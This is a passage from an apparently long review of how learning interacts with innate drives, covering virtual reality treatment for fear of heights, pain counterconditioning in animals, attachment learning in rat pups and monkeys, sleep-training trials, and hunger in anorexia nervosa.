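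Fear of heights is the most common phobia. About one person in five reports having had a strong, unreasonable fear of heights at some time, and about one in twenty meets the criteria for a diagnosis. Because most people never develop the phobia, it does not fit the working definition of "innate". A milder wariness of steep drops may well be innate, and people may also be prepared to learn a fear of heights more easily than a fear of harmless objects such as carpets. The phobia is therefore better described as a deeply formed fear that may build on an innate one. Treatment that reduces it may remove only the learned fear and leave the ordinary wariness intact.

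In *Automated psychological therapy using immersive virtual reality for treatment of fear*, Freeman, Haselton and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 100 adults with a fear of heights to virtual reality treatment or to their usual care, which in practice meant no treatment. One of the largest earlier trials had 33 participants. Over two weeks, the 49 people in the treatment group spent an average of about two hours in a simulated ten-storey building. A computer-generated coach took them to higher and higher floors and set them tasks such as rescuing a cat from a tree or walking onto a platform over the central hall.

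Participants rated their fears on a questionnaire scored from 16 to 80. By the end of treatment, the average score had fallen by 24.5 points in the treatment group and 1.2 in the other group. Two weeks later, the total falls were 25.1 and 1.5 points. For every 1.3 people treated, one more person at least halved their fear than would have without treatment.

Freeman and colleagues' treatment was similar to exposure therapy, in which people repeatedly face what they fear without coming to harm. But the coach told participants to test their predictions, such as that they would fall or the building would collapse, rather than wait on each floor until their anxiety faded. The coach also told them to stop protecting themselves by holding on to things or looking away. These habits may have the same effect on people with a phobia as the open shelter had on the mice, because someone who grips the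 railing throughout can believe that the railing kept them safe.

The trial has several weaknesses as evidence about the fear itself. The questionnaire asked people to imagine being on a ladder or a high balcony, so it did not measure what they would feel or do there. The comparison group had no substitute treatment, so some of the improvement may have come from attention or from expecting to get better. The company that owns the software also helped design the trial and employed some of the researchers.

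*Effectiveness of a stand-alone, smartphone-based virtual reality exposure app to reduce fear* reports a trial that addresses one of these problems by using a real tower. Participants climbed a lookout tower with 14 platforms as far as their fear allowed, scoring one point for each platform they reached and another for looking down from it for ten seconds. Unlike the questionnaire, this test measures what people do at a real height. But a person can climb higher while being just as frightened, so the researchers also asked participants to rate their fear while on the tower.

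Behaviour and feeling can change at different speeds. *Re-encountering the phobic cue within days after a reconsolidation intervention is crucial* (Peters, Filmer and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier treatment for spider fear that aimed to weaken the fear memory by giving people a drug just after they had recalled it. They stopped avoiding spiders almost at once but said they felt less afraid only later, so their early behaviour alone would have wrongly suggested that the fear had already gone. In a new trial of 69 people with a spider phobia, meeting a spider again within days of the treatment was crucial for a lasting fall in fear.

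### How often the fear returns

Exposure therapy is usually thought to work like extinction, so some fear should return in people as it does in laboratory animals. *Heart Rate Variability Predicts Therapy Outcome in Anxiety Disorders* cites older estimates that 19% to 62% of successfully treated patients have some return of fear. The range is wide partly because "some return" can mean anything from a brief moment of fear to a full relapse. *From Extinction Learning to Anxiety Treatment* attributes these returns to the survival of the original fear memory.

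Results for specific phobias, which concern one kind of object or situation, are often better. *The association between fear extinction, the ability to accomplish exposure* found no return of fear after treatment on questionnaires or in how close people would go to what they feared. But at the closest point they could reach, people reported more fear at a later follow-up than at the end of treatment. They did no worse in an unfamiliar place than where they had been treated, unlike the rats that started pressing a lever again when their chamber changed.

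Some people continue to improve in the year or more after virtual reality treatment, according to several studies cited in *Is Continued Improvement After Automated Virtual Reality Exposure Therapy for Spider Phobia*. One explanation is that people who are less afraid stop avoiding spiders, which gives them more exposure. The paper found some support for this, since people who planned more encounters with spiders tended to improve more over the following year. But its detailed analysis supported a cycle of exposure and improvement only for self-reported symptoms, and only in the first few months.

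The effects after several years are less clear. *Treating Multiple Chemical Sensitivity as a Specific Phobia Using Cognitive Behavioural Therapy* cites a review that found benefits for specific phobia up to six months after cognitive behavioural therapy, which usually includes exposure. The review found too few good studies to draw further conclusions. The treatments clearly reduce avoidance and reported fear for many people, but these results give little reason to think that people lose the capacity to fear heights or spiders, especially as a bad experience could presumably frighten them again.

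### Dogs that salivated at a shock

Pain is a harder case than fear of a shadow because pain is itself unpleasant. A mouse can learn that a shadow is harmless. A painful shock does hurt, so a dog can only learn that something good follows it.

In 1912 Eroféeva, a student of Pavlov's, published an experiment in which she gave dogs an electric shock to one part of the skin just before feeding them. At first the dogs defended themselves against the shock. After repeated pairings they stopped resisting and salivated instead, as other dogs in the laboratory did when they heard a metronome. This is an example of counterconditioning, in which the shock became a signal for food, a primary reward.

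When Eroféeva moved the shock to other parts of the body, the dogs did not salivate and became very agitated, and the response she had trained at the first spot almost disappeared as well. Their defensive reaction to shock had therefore survived the training, and they had not learned that shocks in general were harmless.

In the temporal-difference model, a dog could accept a shock that hurts as much as before. Suppose the shock has a reward of −4, the food that follows one step later has a reward of 10, and the discount factor is 0.9. Their combined value is −4 + 0.9 × 10 = 5, so the dog should accept the shock even though the shock itself still contributes −4. If the shock had a reward of −12, the total would be −3 and the dog should still want to avoid it. The model thus predicts that food can outweigh moderate pain but not severe pain, without changing how bad either is.

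The calculation doesn't explain why the dogs stopped defending themselves. Struggling is a Pavlovian response to pain, so if the pain was as strong as before, it should still have triggered some struggling. Preparing to eat may inhibit defence, much as the vLGN inhibits escape in mice, or the shock may have felt less unpleasant to the dogs while they expected food. Their behaviour fits both explanations, and dogs cannot describe what they feel.

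### Whether the shock itself became less unpleasant

If pairing a shock with food makes the shock less unpleasant, it should then be a weaker punishment for other behaviour. In 1975 John Pearce and Anthony Dickinson found that shock suppressed rats' behaviour less effectively once it had come to signal food. This is closer to a change in a primary reward than anything Eroféeva observed, because it concerns the shock's effect on other behaviour.

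But rats that have learned to expect food after a shock may still expect it in the new task. That expectation would offset the pain, as in the calculation, so the shock would suppress their behaviour less even if it hurt just as much. To separate the two explanations, researchers could first give the rats shocks without food until they stopped expecting it. If the shock then regained its full effect, the pairing would have changed what the rats expected after a shock but not how much it hurt. If the shock still suppressed their behaviour less than it did in rats given the same number of shocks but never the pairing, the shock itself would probably have become less unpleasant.

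A signal that has been paired with food can still become frightening if it is later paired with shock. Dickinson (1976), in *Appetitive-aversion interactions*, trained rats with a tone paired first with food and then with shock. They learned to fear the tone slightly faster than rats that had previously received the tone and food at unrelated times. They learned more slowly than rats that had never heard the tone, but that could be because the tone was already familiar to them.

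In experiments published in 1952, the psychiatrist Joseph Wolpe used food to reduce fear in cats. He first sounded a signal and then gave the cats strong shocks in a cage. For days after the shocks stopped, the cats remained afraid of the cage and would not eat there even when they were very hungry. Wolpe then fed them in places increasingly similar to the original room, until they ate in the cage itself. But their fear returned when he sounded the signal again. His method changed how the cats responded to a place they connected with pain, but it provides no evidence that shocks hurt them less. The method became the basis of systematic desensitisation, in which patients relax while they face increasingly frightening things. Systematic desensitisation was a forerunner of modern exposure treatments.

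### Reward and felt pain in people

People can say how much something hurts, which should make it easier to separate pain from its meaning, but rewarding them for certain answers may change what they report without changing what they feel. In *Placebo hypoalgesia induced by operant conditioning*, researchers first applied ten equally painful stimuli to the forearm of each participant, who rated each one. They then put an inactive ointment on the arm and attached a fake device. Participants in the experimental groups were rewarded whenever they rated the pain lower than before and punished whenever they rated it the same or higher. Depending on the group, the rewards and punishments were words, tokens or social reactions.

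A participant in an experiment that rewards lower pain ratings can earn the reward by feeling less pain or by choosing a lower number. The reward directly affects the rating, and affects the pain only indirectly, if at all. Even if the low ratings continued after the rewards stopped, the person might have got used to giving them.

*Differential Operant Conditioning of Emotional‐Motivational and Sensory‐Discriminative Pain Responses* used tasks that are harder to pass by simply reporting a different number. In one task, participants had to notice small changes in a painful stimulus, and in the other they could act to avoid pain they expected. Halfway through each task, the researchers started paying 0.20 Swiss francs for every correct answer or successful avoidance. As a control, participants also received payments in the order an earlier participant had earned them, regardless of their own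 performance. This control separates the effect of rewarding a particular response from the general excitement of winning money.

Testing whether people can tell two stimuli apart measures something that a rating doesn't, because someone who can't feel the difference can only guess. The results can still have other explanations, since a person who is paid to notice small changes may attend more closely without feeling more or less pain. Avoidance is also ambiguous, because people may work harder to escape a pain when they are paid to escape it, however unpleasant it is.

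In both experiments the reward depended on how people responded to pain. In Eroféeva's, the pain signalled a reward that the dog received whatever it did. A human version would use two equally strong painful stimuli, one followed by money and the other by nothing, and would pay the same amount whatever the participants said. Participants would rate the intensity and unpleasantness of each stimulus separately. If only the unpleasantness ratings fell, the researchers could then stop the payments. If those ratings rose again once people no longer expected money, that would suggest that the expectation had made the pain easier to bear. Ratings that stayed low for weeks, and in other settings, would be much better evidence that learning had changed the pain.

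## Attachment and crying in infancy

Fear and pain usually make an animal move away from whatever caused them. Attachment keeps an infant close to its caregiver, so these motives conflict when the caregiver hurts the infant.

The tendency to form an attachment fits the working sense of "innate", but an infant has to learn whom to attach to. Newborn rats can't see or hear, so they find their mother by smell, and pups that can't smell rarely survive. Opendak and Sullivan (2016) explain in *Unique neurobiology during the sensitive period for attachment* that pups will accept almost any odour as their mother's. If a researcher adds a new scent to the amniotic fluid a few days before birth, it guides the newborn pups to the nipple. Pups also learn to respond to peppermint on the mother's body as they would to her own smell.

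### Pups that approach the smell of a shock

Most of this evidence comes from the laboratory of the neuroscientist Regina Sullivan, who studied what rat pups learn when an odour is paired with pain. In *Good memories of bad events in infancy* (2000), Sullivan, Landers and colleagues exposed pups to odours together with electric shocks. Older pups later avoided the odour, as adult rats do, but very young pups approached it. *Early Life Trauma and Attachment* (Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan, 2014) describes a common version of the experiment, which uses a peppermint odour and a shock of 0.5 milliamperes. Pups learn to approach the odour up to about day 9 after birth and start learning to avoid it at about day 10.

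The young pups do feel the shock. They cry out, and their pain threshold changes little during this period. In *Sexually dimorphic effects of early life stress in rat pups*, pups chose peppermint in a maze if it had reliably accompanied a shock. Pups that had smelled it without shocks, or had received shocks at unpredictable times, showed no preference, so familiarity with the odour doesn't explain the choice. The learned odour also helps pups attach to a nipple, as their mother's smell does.

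A temporal-difference learner would instead avoid the odour, because predicting a shock should give it a negative value. *Developmental Neurobiology of the Rat Attachment System and Its Modulation by Stress* (Bisaz and Sullivan, 2012) attributes the pups' behaviour to the locus coeruleus, a small brain region that releases the chemical messenger noradrenaline. In a young pup, it responds for 20 to 30 seconds to either a one-second shock or a second of stroking. In an adult, the response lasts only milliseconds. The long response releases a large amount of noradrenaline into the olfactory bulb, which processes smells. If researchers infuse noradrenaline there while a pup smells something new, the pup comes to prefer the smell, but it doesn't if they block the noradrenaline receptors.

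At this age, stroking and a moderate shock both teach a pup to approach the odour that came with them. The shock still hurts, but the pain does not lower the odour's learned value. Bisaz and Sullivan suggest that this keeps pups from learning to avoid their mother when she steps on them or handles them roughly, as mother rats sometimes do. A pup that avoided its mother's smell would lose its only source of milk and warmth.

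The protection has limits. *Ontogeny of odor-LiCl vs. odor-shock learning* reports that even week-old pups learned to avoid an odour when trained with a stronger shock of 1.2 milliamperes or an injection that made them sick. *Freezing suppression by oxytocin in central amygdala allows alternate defensive behaviours* describes earlier work in which pups six or seven days old learned to avoid an odour that they had smelled in the presence of a mother who feared it.

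### How the mother's presence changes what pups learn

The period up to about day 9 is a sensitive period, a stage of development when an experience has effects that it would not have later. It ends partly because the pups' stress response matures. Adult rats need the amygdala to learn fear, but young pups learn about the odour and the moderate shock without it. Young pups also release little corticosterone, the main stress hormone in rats, when shocked. By about day 10 they release enough for the amygdala to become involved, and they learn to avoid the odour.

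For several days after that, the outcome depends on whether the mother is present. In *Maternal presence serves as a switch between learning fear and attraction*, Moriceau and Sullivan (2006) gave odour-shock training to pups aged 12 to 15 days. Pups trained alone learned to avoid the odour, while pups trained with their mother present learned to prefer it, and their amygdala did not become active. According to *Neurobiology of Parental Regulation of the Infant and Its Disruption by Trauma*, the mother's smell suppresses the hormonal stress response, and the lack of corticosterone prevents the amygdala from taking part in the learning.

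Researchers tested this explanation by changing the hormone directly. Moriceau, Wilson and colleagues (2006), in *Dual Circuitry for Odor–Shock Conditioning during Infancy*, found that corticosterone switches pups between fear and attraction. The main results fit together as follows:

| Age of the pups | Conditions during training | Later response to the odour |
|---|---|---|
| Up to day 9 | No change to the hormone | Approach |
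| Up to day 9 | Extra corticosterone | Avoidance |
| Day 12 | Adrenal glands, which make corticosterone, removed | Approach |
| Days 12–15 | Alone | Avoidance |
| Days 12–15 | Mother present | Approach |
| Days 12–15 | Mother present, corticosterone restored | Avoidance |

The last row is the most informative because it separates the mother's effect on corticosterone from her other possible effects, such as distracting the pups or keeping them warm. When the researchers restored corticosterone, even in the amygdala alone, the pups learned avoidance although their mother was still there. She therefore could not have prevented this learning without lowering the hormone. In *Developmental transitions in amygdala PKC isoforms and AMPA receptor expression*, raising corticosterone on day 8 enabled avoidance learning and lowering it on day 12 prevented it, but changing the hormone level on day 16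 did neither.

Poor care may end the sensitive period early. Hancock and Becht-Buss (2026), in *Preverbal trauma as a history-dependent response architecture*, discuss pups whose mothers had too little bedding to build a proper nest, a shortage that disrupts maternal care. These pups had more corticosterone and learned to avoid the odour at an age when other pups still learned to prefer it. Hancock and Becht-Buss warn against applying the details to people, because human infants don't depend on smell in the same way.

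Some evidence suggests a similar switch in children. According to *Infant Attachment and Social Modification of Stress Neurobiology*, children came to prefer a signal for something unpleasant if they had learned about it with their mother, and to dislike it if they had learned alone.

All these experiments tested how an attraction forms. The pups had no attachment to peppermint beforehand, so the results don't show whether pain can break an existing attachment. The shocks also came regardless of what the pups did, so they were not punishment in the strict sense.

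### Infants that return to what hurts them

Experiments on imprinting come closer to testing punishment. In imprinting, a newly hatched bird learns to follow a moving object, normally its mother. In the 1950s and 1960s the American ethologist Eckhard Hess found that painful shocks strengthened imprinting in ducklings. He also observed that a duckling followed him more closely after he accidentally stepped on its toes. Age mattered here too. Hess and Joseph Kovach reported in 1963 that shock increased following in chicks less than a day old but reduced it in chicks about two days old.

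The psychologist Harry Harlow studied attachments that had already formed in infant rhesus monkeys. He raised the infants with cloth-covered dummies, to which they clung as they would to a mother. In a 1963 experiment with Leonard Rosenblum, some of the dummies blew compressed air, which monkeys strongly dislike, at the infants. These infants spent more time on their dummies than infants with harmless ones did. Harlow's group later built dummies that shook violently, threw the infant off or pushed out blunt spikes. The infants waited until the dummy was still, then climbed back on. Infants whose real mothers hit and bit them also kept trying to make contact.

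Punishment may increase clinging because it frightens the infant, and a frightened infant needs more comfort. In the earlier example, a penalty for eating did not change how rewarding the meal was, but punishing an infant for clinging could make contact more rewarding. If so, a stronger punishment might be even less effective.

But Harlow's infants may have returned to the punishing dummy because it was the only soft thing in the cage. Offering a second, harmless dummy would help test this explanation. If the infants moved to it, punishment would have changed where they sought comfort without reducing their need for comfort. Harlow's accounts of the more extreme dummies also mostly describe a few animals, so they are better evidence that attachment can survive punishment than of how often it does.

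### Maltreated children and later harm

No one could ethically run such experiments on children, so the evidence comes from families in which maltreatment has already happened. Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan write that human infants seek and stay close to their caregivers even if the caregivers are abusive. But attachments to abusive caregivers often look different from others.

Psychologists usually assess attachment at about one year of age with Mary Ainsworth's Strange Situation procedure. A parent briefly leaves the child in an unfamiliar room, and observers record whether the child seeks comfort and settles when the parent returns. In 1989, Vicki Carlson and colleagues used the procedure with 22 maltreated infants and 21 others from similarly poor families. They classified 82% of the maltreated infants as disorganised, compared with 19% of the others. A disorganised infant still seeks the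 parent but also seems afraid. It might approach with its head turned away, or start towards the parent and then freeze.

Maltreatment may also make a caregiver less able to comfort a child. *The Neurobiology of Infant Attachment-Trauma and Disruption of Parent–Infant Interactions* reports that a parent's presence does less to reduce the stress response to a threat in infants raised in adverse conditions. This is closer to a weakened drive than a change in behaviour would be, because relief from distress is a large part of what makes a caregiver rewarding. But the infant might still need comfort as much as before and get less of it from this caregiver. To tell the difference, researchers would have to see how the child responds to a reliable new caregiver.

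Normal-looking attachment in infancy doesn't rule out harm either. Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan review research on two kinds of early trauma in rats: odour-shock training and being raised by an abusive mother. Neither had much immediate effect on the pups' behaviour, but both led to depressive-like behaviour later in life and to disturbances in the amygdala and the hormonal stress system. The odour that the rats had learned in infancy could bring their adult behaviour back towards normal, so it apparently still comforted them even though it had once accompanied shocks.

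### How sleep training works

Parents who ignore a crying baby withdraw a reward rather than punish attachment. Newborns cry without learning to, but babies can also learn to cry for a parent if crying reliably brings one. Extinction-based sleep training relies on the assumption that a parent's attention sustains night-time crying, so crying should decline once the attention stops.

Blunden, Etherton and Hauck (2016), in *Resistance to Cry Intensive Sleep Intervention in Young Children*, describe three versions:

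- In "cry it out", parents ignore all crying until a set time in the morning unless they think the child is ill, hurt or in danger.
- In "controlled crying", parents return briefly at set intervals until the child settles alone.
- In "camping out", a parent stays in the room while the child falls asleep and moves further away each night.

In controlled crying, the parent still comes back to a crying child, so it isn't pure extinction. If parents wait three minutes before their first visit and add three minutes to each later wait, their first four visits come after a total of 3, 9, 18 and 30 minutes of waiting. The delays make crying less effective at bringing the parents back, but not useless.

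When parents ignore crying, it often gets worse before it declines. Parents who give in at that point teach the child that long, loud crying works when short crying doesn't. Many parents find extinction too distressing to continue or refuse to try it. In one study that Blunden, Etherton and Hauck cite, 22 of 71 parents chose not to use it, and in another, 10% dropped out because they would not ignore crying.

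The first published case, from 1959, shows how quickly the method can work and how easily crying can return. The psychologist C. D. Williams described a 21-month-old boy who had been seriously ill and had become used to constant attention. He screamed at bedtime unless an adult stayed until he fell asleep. His parents began putting him to bed and leaving. He cried for 45 minutes the first time, but by the tenth he smiled as they left. About a week later he cried when his aunt put him to bed, and she went back and stayed with him. The tantrums returned at full strength, so he had evidently not lost what he had learned about crying, and the family had to repeat the extinction.

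### Trials of sleep training

Infants' sleep also matures and becomes more continuous over the first six months (Landsem and Cheetham, 2022, *Infant sleep as a topic in healthcare guidance of parents*). Trials of sleep training therefore need a comparison group, because a baby who sleeps better after two months of training might have improved without it.

In the largest trial with a long follow-up, Harriet Hiscock and colleagues recruited 328 Melbourne families whose babies had sleep problems at seven months. Nurses offered the parents in one group a choice of controlled crying or camping out. At 12 months, 39% of these parents still reported a sleep problem, compared with 55% in the other group. In the five-year follow-up, Anna Price and colleagues (2012) assessed 225 of the children at age six and found no significant differences between the groups in behaviour, sleep, stress hormones or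 closeness to parents.

This is good evidence against large, lasting harm, but weaker evidence about how ignoring crying affects a particular child, because parents chose their own method and some may have used neither. Nearly a third of the families were also missing by the end.

Michael Gradisar and colleagues (2016) tested a more uniform treatment, but with only 43 infants aged 6 to 16 months. They assigned 14 to controlled crying, 15 to a later bedtime that made them sleepier, and 14 to a group whose parents received only information about sleep. Infants in both treatment groups fell asleep faster than those in the information group, and the controlled-crying group also woke less. A year later, the groups did not differ significantly in behavioural problems or in attachment as measured by the Strange Situation. But with groups this small, the trial could have missed a considerable effect.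 For example, if 9 of 14 children in one group and 5 of 14 in another had been securely attached, the difference would not have been statistically significant.

Some parents prefer a method that doesn't involve ignoring a crying baby. In *Do responsive sleep interventions impact mental health in mother/infant dyads*, Blunden, Osborne and King (2022) compared controlled crying with a "responsive" method, in which parents pat the baby to sleep and over several days replace touch with their voice. They randomly assigned 41 infants, 15 to the responsive method, 18 to controlled crying and 8 to usual care. Ten families withdrew because they disliked their assignment, nine of them from the controlled crying group. The mothers who remained in that group were probably more comfortable with ignoring their baby's cries than those who left.

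Over eight weeks, average sleep increased by 25 minutes with controlled crying, 12 with the responsive method and 7 with usual care, but these differences weren't significant. Infants in the responsive group woke least often at two of the four measurements. Blunden, Osborne and King conclude that the responsive method was less stressful for mothers, but the evidence for this is thin. The only significant difference in stress ratings came at the first measurement, a week before training according to the study's timetable, and only one mother in the controlled-crying group was still giving ratings at the end.

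Ayten Bilgin and Dieter Wolke (2020) asked the mothers of 178 infants how often they left their baby to cry, beginning shortly after birth. At 18 months, children whose mothers had sometimes or often left them to cry were no less securely attached than the others and had no more behavioural problems. The mothers chose for themselves how to respond, so those with calmer babies may have been more willing to leave them to cry. Critics also argued that the sample was too small to rule out an effect on attachment.

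### Does comforting a baby teach it to cry?

In 1972 Silvia Bell and Mary Ainsworth reported that babies whose mothers responded promptly to crying cried less by the end of their first year, and used more varied gestures, expressions and sounds. If a parent's arrival rewards crying, prompt comfort should have made them cry more. The study followed 26 infants through that year, with home visits of about four hours every three weeks. Babies whose mothers ignored more of their crying in one quarter of the year tended to cry more in the next. Bell and Ainsworth concluded that prompt comfort makes a baby confident that its mother will come, so it has less reason to cry.

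In 1977, Jacob Gewirtz and Elizabeth Boyd argued that Bell and Ainsworth's measures and statistics did not support a causal conclusion. For example, a baby that cries a lot gives its mother more chances to ignore it, so crying and ignoring can rise together even if ignoring has no effect on crying. They also argued that the findings were compatible with reinforcement, because the effect of a response depends on what the baby is doing when the mother responds. A mother who comes after ten seconds of fussing rewards brief fussing, while one who gives in after ten minutes of crying rewards prolonged crying. The mother who responds promptly could therefore have the quieter baby, even though both rewarded crying.

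The two theories therefore make the same prediction about some mothers, but for different reasons. Bell and Ainsworth explain it by the need behind the crying, which comfort reduces, and Gewirtz and Boyd by the learned value of crying. Ainsworth and Bell defended their analysis in a reply, and the dispute continued.

Later research supported parts of the reinforcement view. In experiments with infants aged 6 to 11 months, Gewirtz and Martha Peláez-Nogueras found that babies protested more at their mother's departure when she responded to their protests, and less when she responded to other behaviour instead. In a study of 50 infants at home, published in 2000, Marinus van IJzendoorn and Frans Hubbard found that babies whose mothers ignored more of their crying in the first weeks cried slightly less often in the following weeks. They suggested that mothers may do best to respond quickly to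 severe distress and let babies deal with mild fussing themselves. Crying seems to depend partly on its consequences, but these studies don't show that babies who protest less also miss their mothers less.

### The dispute over cortisol

A baby that has stopped crying might still be distressed, so researchers have measured cortisol, the main human stress hormone. Wendy Middlemiss and colleagues (2012) studied 25 infants aged 4 to 10 months in a residential sleep programme where staff left them to fall asleep alone. By the third night the infants no longer cried at bedtime, but their cortisol was as high as on the first. Their mothers' cortisol had fallen, and the researchers argued that the stress responses of mother and child were no longer synchronized.

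If the infants were still distressed, extinction had stopped their crying without relieving their distress. But the study had no comparison group, and the infants were sleeping in an unfamiliar place. Blunden, Etherton and Hauck add that researchers had no normal range for infant cortisol, so it is hard to say whether these levels were high.

Gradisar and colleagues found no sign of increased stress, but they measured cortisol in saliva collected the morning after. Blunden, Osborne and King point out that after a brief stress such as an injection, infants' cortisol peaks within 20 to 30 minutes and returns to normal after 120 to 150 minutes. A morning sample would therefore miss a rise at bedtime, although it might detect a lasting change caused by repeated stress.

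In their own trial, they took saliva samples before bedtime and about 40 minutes after bedtime began, and found no difference between the groups. Only 17 infants had usable samples, six of them in the controlled-crying group. Most of the infants also seem to have been calm. On the first night, 12 of 16 mothers said after the separation that their baby was not crying. The result therefore provides little evidence about babies who cry for a long time.

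Cortisol may be a poor measure of distress at this age. Rincón-Cortés and Sullivan cite evidence that human infants' cortisol response to stress weakens over the first year, which may resemble the period when rat pups release little corticosterone. Those pups cried out when shocked even though their corticosterone hardly rose, so a baby could likewise be very upset without a clear rise in cortisol.

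### Whether the need for the caregiver weakens

Wendy Hall and colleagues (2015) used motion sensors, which can record whether a baby wakes even if it doesn't cry, in a trial of 235 families in Canada. One group of parents learned about infant sleep and controlled crying. Six weeks later, these parents reported fewer awakenings than the comparison group did, but the sensors recorded no difference. Nearly all the infants in both groups still woke at least twice a night. Infants in the first group had apparently become less likely to call for their parents when they woke.

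This fits a change in policy and learned value. A baby that wakes at night has learned that crying doesn't bring anyone quickly, or that it can get back to sleep without help. If it has learned to settle itself, it may need its parents less at that moment, so it hasn't necessarily just given up. The change is limited to that situation, and the same baby may still cry for a parent after a fall or when a stranger picks it up.

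If sleep training weakened the attachment drive, the child would seek its parents less, or take less comfort from them, in situations unrelated to the training. The Strange Situation tests this fairly directly, because the child is awake, in a new place and briefly without its parent. Gradisar and colleagues found no sign of such a change, and neither did Bilgin and Wolke. Their studies could have missed a modest effect, and the Strange Situation classifies the pattern of an attachment rather than measuring its strength. Still, the evidence suggests that sleep training reduces one way of signalling at night and leaves the need for the caregiver largely intact.

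## Hunger in anorexia nervosa

People with anorexia nervosa can act against hunger for years, whereas sleep training changes what a baby does about one need for part of the night. They eat too little to stay at a healthy weight, are intensely afraid of gaining weight, and often feel overweight even when emaciated. *Computational Perspectives on Cognition in Anorexia Nervosa* (Radzikowska, Pike and Hall-McMaster, 2025) reports that up to 2% of women and 0.3% of men have the illness at some time in their lives, and that their risk of death is about five times that of the general population.

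Anorexia is the strongest apparent case of people overriding a survival drive, because hunger should become harder to resist as they lose weight. In the homeostatic model, a fixed penalty for eating no longer deters an agent once it is hungry enough. A person who keeps refusing food while starving must differ from that agent. The penalty may grow along with hunger, hunger may not grow as it should, or the person may not decide whether to eat by comparing the two.

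Nobody has trained people to develop anorexia under controlled conditions, so researchers have no record of which consequences followed a patient's first diets, and no comparison group that experienced the same consequences by design. *Reinforcement Learning and Decision Making in Anorexia Nervosa* (Wierenga, Brown and Reilly, 2025) points out that most people have experiences that could teach them to restrict food, yet few develop the illness. Researchers also tend to study patients late in the illness. The women tested in *Changes in brain and behavior during food-based decision-making following treatment* (Foerde, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) had been ill for an average of 8.6 years, long enough for starvation itself to have affected the results.

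### Whether people with anorexia are hungry

Blood hormone levels show that the body still responds to the shortage of food. Seidel, Jensen and colleagues (2021), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis Finds Increased Blood Levels*, found that people with anorexia have more ghrelin, the hormone that increases hunger, than healthy people. Levels were higher in both the restricting type, in which people lose weight mainly through dieting, fasting or exercise, and the binge-eating/purging type. Ghrelin falls during treatment but stays above the healthy level. The rise looks like an ordinary response to starvation, although *Biased Ghrelin Receptor Signaling and the Dopaminergic System as Potential Targets* treats the direction of causation as unsettled.

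High ghrelin doesn't necessarily mean strong hunger, because the brain might not respond to the hormone. *New Insights in Anorexia Nervosa* calls this ghrelin resistance. *Molecular Mechanisms and Health Benefits of Ghrelin* supports the idea, reporting that extra ghrelin increased patients' appetite only slightly. But in another study, patients whose ghrelin fell more after breakfast also had a larger drop in their desire to eat, a relationship not found in healthy people. This would be surprising if ghrelin had no effect on patients' appetite, so any resistance is probably partial.

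Patients' reports of hunger are hard to interpret. Kovacs, Csapo and colleagues (2026), in *Cariprazine as a candidate for drug repurposing in anorexia nervosa*, write that patients often report little awareness of hunger and find it hard to distinguish from anxiety. A patient could therefore be hungry and mistake it for anxiety. Some patients may also have reason to deny being hungry, since admitting it could bring pressure to eat.

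Binge eating is better evidence that the drive survives. Of the 24 hospital patients in the study by Foerde and colleagues, 15 had the binge-eating/purging type. So did 14 of the 30 patients in a study by Muratore, Hartnett and colleagues (2026), *Different Brain Regions Support Deliberation during Food Choice*. Not everyone with this type binges, because purging alone qualifies, and people can binge for reasons other than hunger. Still, a person who had lost the drive to eat would have little reason to binge.

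When hospital treatment programmes reward them for eating, patients can also eat the roughly 4,000 kilocalories a day that they need to regain weight. Once they go home and the rewards stop, they often lose weight again. In two studies of laboratory meals, patients who had returned to a normal weight felt better psychologically but still ate fewer calories and less fat than healthy volunteers. The rewards changed their behaviour on the ward without making ordinary eating attractive enough to continue.

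### Hunger as a teaching signal

Experiments on mice help explain what a person who refuses food has to overcome. AgRP neurons, found in the hypothalamus, a brain region that regulates bodily needs, become active during starvation. *Neurons for hunger and thirst transmit a negative-valence teaching signal* (2015) reports that mice avoided having these neurons switched on and came to prefer flavours and places they had experienced while researchers silenced them. The neurons also became less active as soon as the mice encountered signs of food. Hunger therefore seems unpleasant in itself, and mice learn to seek whatever ends it.

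*Hunger neurons drive feeding through a sustained, positive reinforcement signal* reports a rival experiment that found a more positive effect. The researchers activated the neurons only before giving mice food. After a single pairing, the mice overate the food that had followed the activation. Their motivation to eat outlasted the neurons' activity, so they can't have been eating only to switch off an unpleasant signal.

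Bacharach, Zappetti and colleagues (2026), in *A hypothalamic circuit links hunger to mesolimbic dopamine to drive feeding*, suggest how both results can be right. When they activated AgRP neurons, food triggered more dopamine release and cocaine triggered less. Silencing these neurons in hungry mice greatly reduced the dopamine response to food. When they suppressed dopamine neurons each time a mouse approached food, the mice approached just as often but ate much less. On this view, hunger is unpleasant and also makes eating more rewarding.

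If human hunger works the same way, someone who refuses a meal stays in an unpleasant state and gives up an unusually large reward. A learning account of anorexia has to identify something that outweighs both, or explain why the person's choices don't depend on them.

### Rewarding weight loss and relief from anxiety

Weight loss might become rewarding. Wierenga and her colleagues describe how a person may begin to restrict food because doing so brings weight loss and praise from others. Hunger would then be as strong as before but compete with a new reward. If this is right, signs of thinness should act as rewards for patients but not for other people.

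Brain imaging gives this prediction some support. Kovacs and colleagues cite a study of adolescents who had recently become ill, in which pictures of underweight bodies produced an exaggerated response in the ventral striatum, a region involved in reward. But this region includes the nucleus accumbens, which can contribute to either desire or dread, as *From Desire to Dread* explains. The response might therefore mean that the pictures either attracted or frightened the patients.

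Radzikowska and colleagues describe an experiment in which people played a gambling game, deciding how far to inflate a balloon before it burst. In one version, the outcomes concerned body size. The 31 patients ill with anorexia and 23 people who had been free of symptoms for over a year changed how much risk they took depending on whether a body could grow or shrink. Body size therefore affected their decisions even when food was not involved. The experiment doesn't show whether they learned to value thinness through the rewards of dieting or began dieting because they already valued it.

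Patients may also restrict food because not eating brings relief. Many become anxious about food, and skipping a meal ends the anxiety, which would reinforce skipping the next one. In one version of this account, eating less may reduce anxiety by lowering serotonin, a chemical messenger that the brain makes from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. If so, lowering tryptophan without starving patients should also calm them. Kovacs and colleagues report that it did in an experiment with ill patients. The result shows how restriction could bring relief, but not that patients restrict food for that reason. Kovacs and colleagues also argue for a particular drug treatment, so their paper is not a neutral survey.

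Adolescents and adults with anorexia seem to learn fear normally, though few studies have tested this, mostly by pairing a signal with a recorded scream. After the scream had stopped coming, the adults expected it more than healthy people did. Wierenga and colleagues report that theories have therefore moved from fear learning towards avoidance, in which a person acts to prevent weight gain, anxiety or stomach discomfort.

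Avoidance can sustain itself, as it did in mice that kept running to a shelter and so never learned that the looming disc was harmless. Anorexia is harder to correct because patients who eat more will gain weight, which confirms the prediction that frightens them most.

### Food choices and habit

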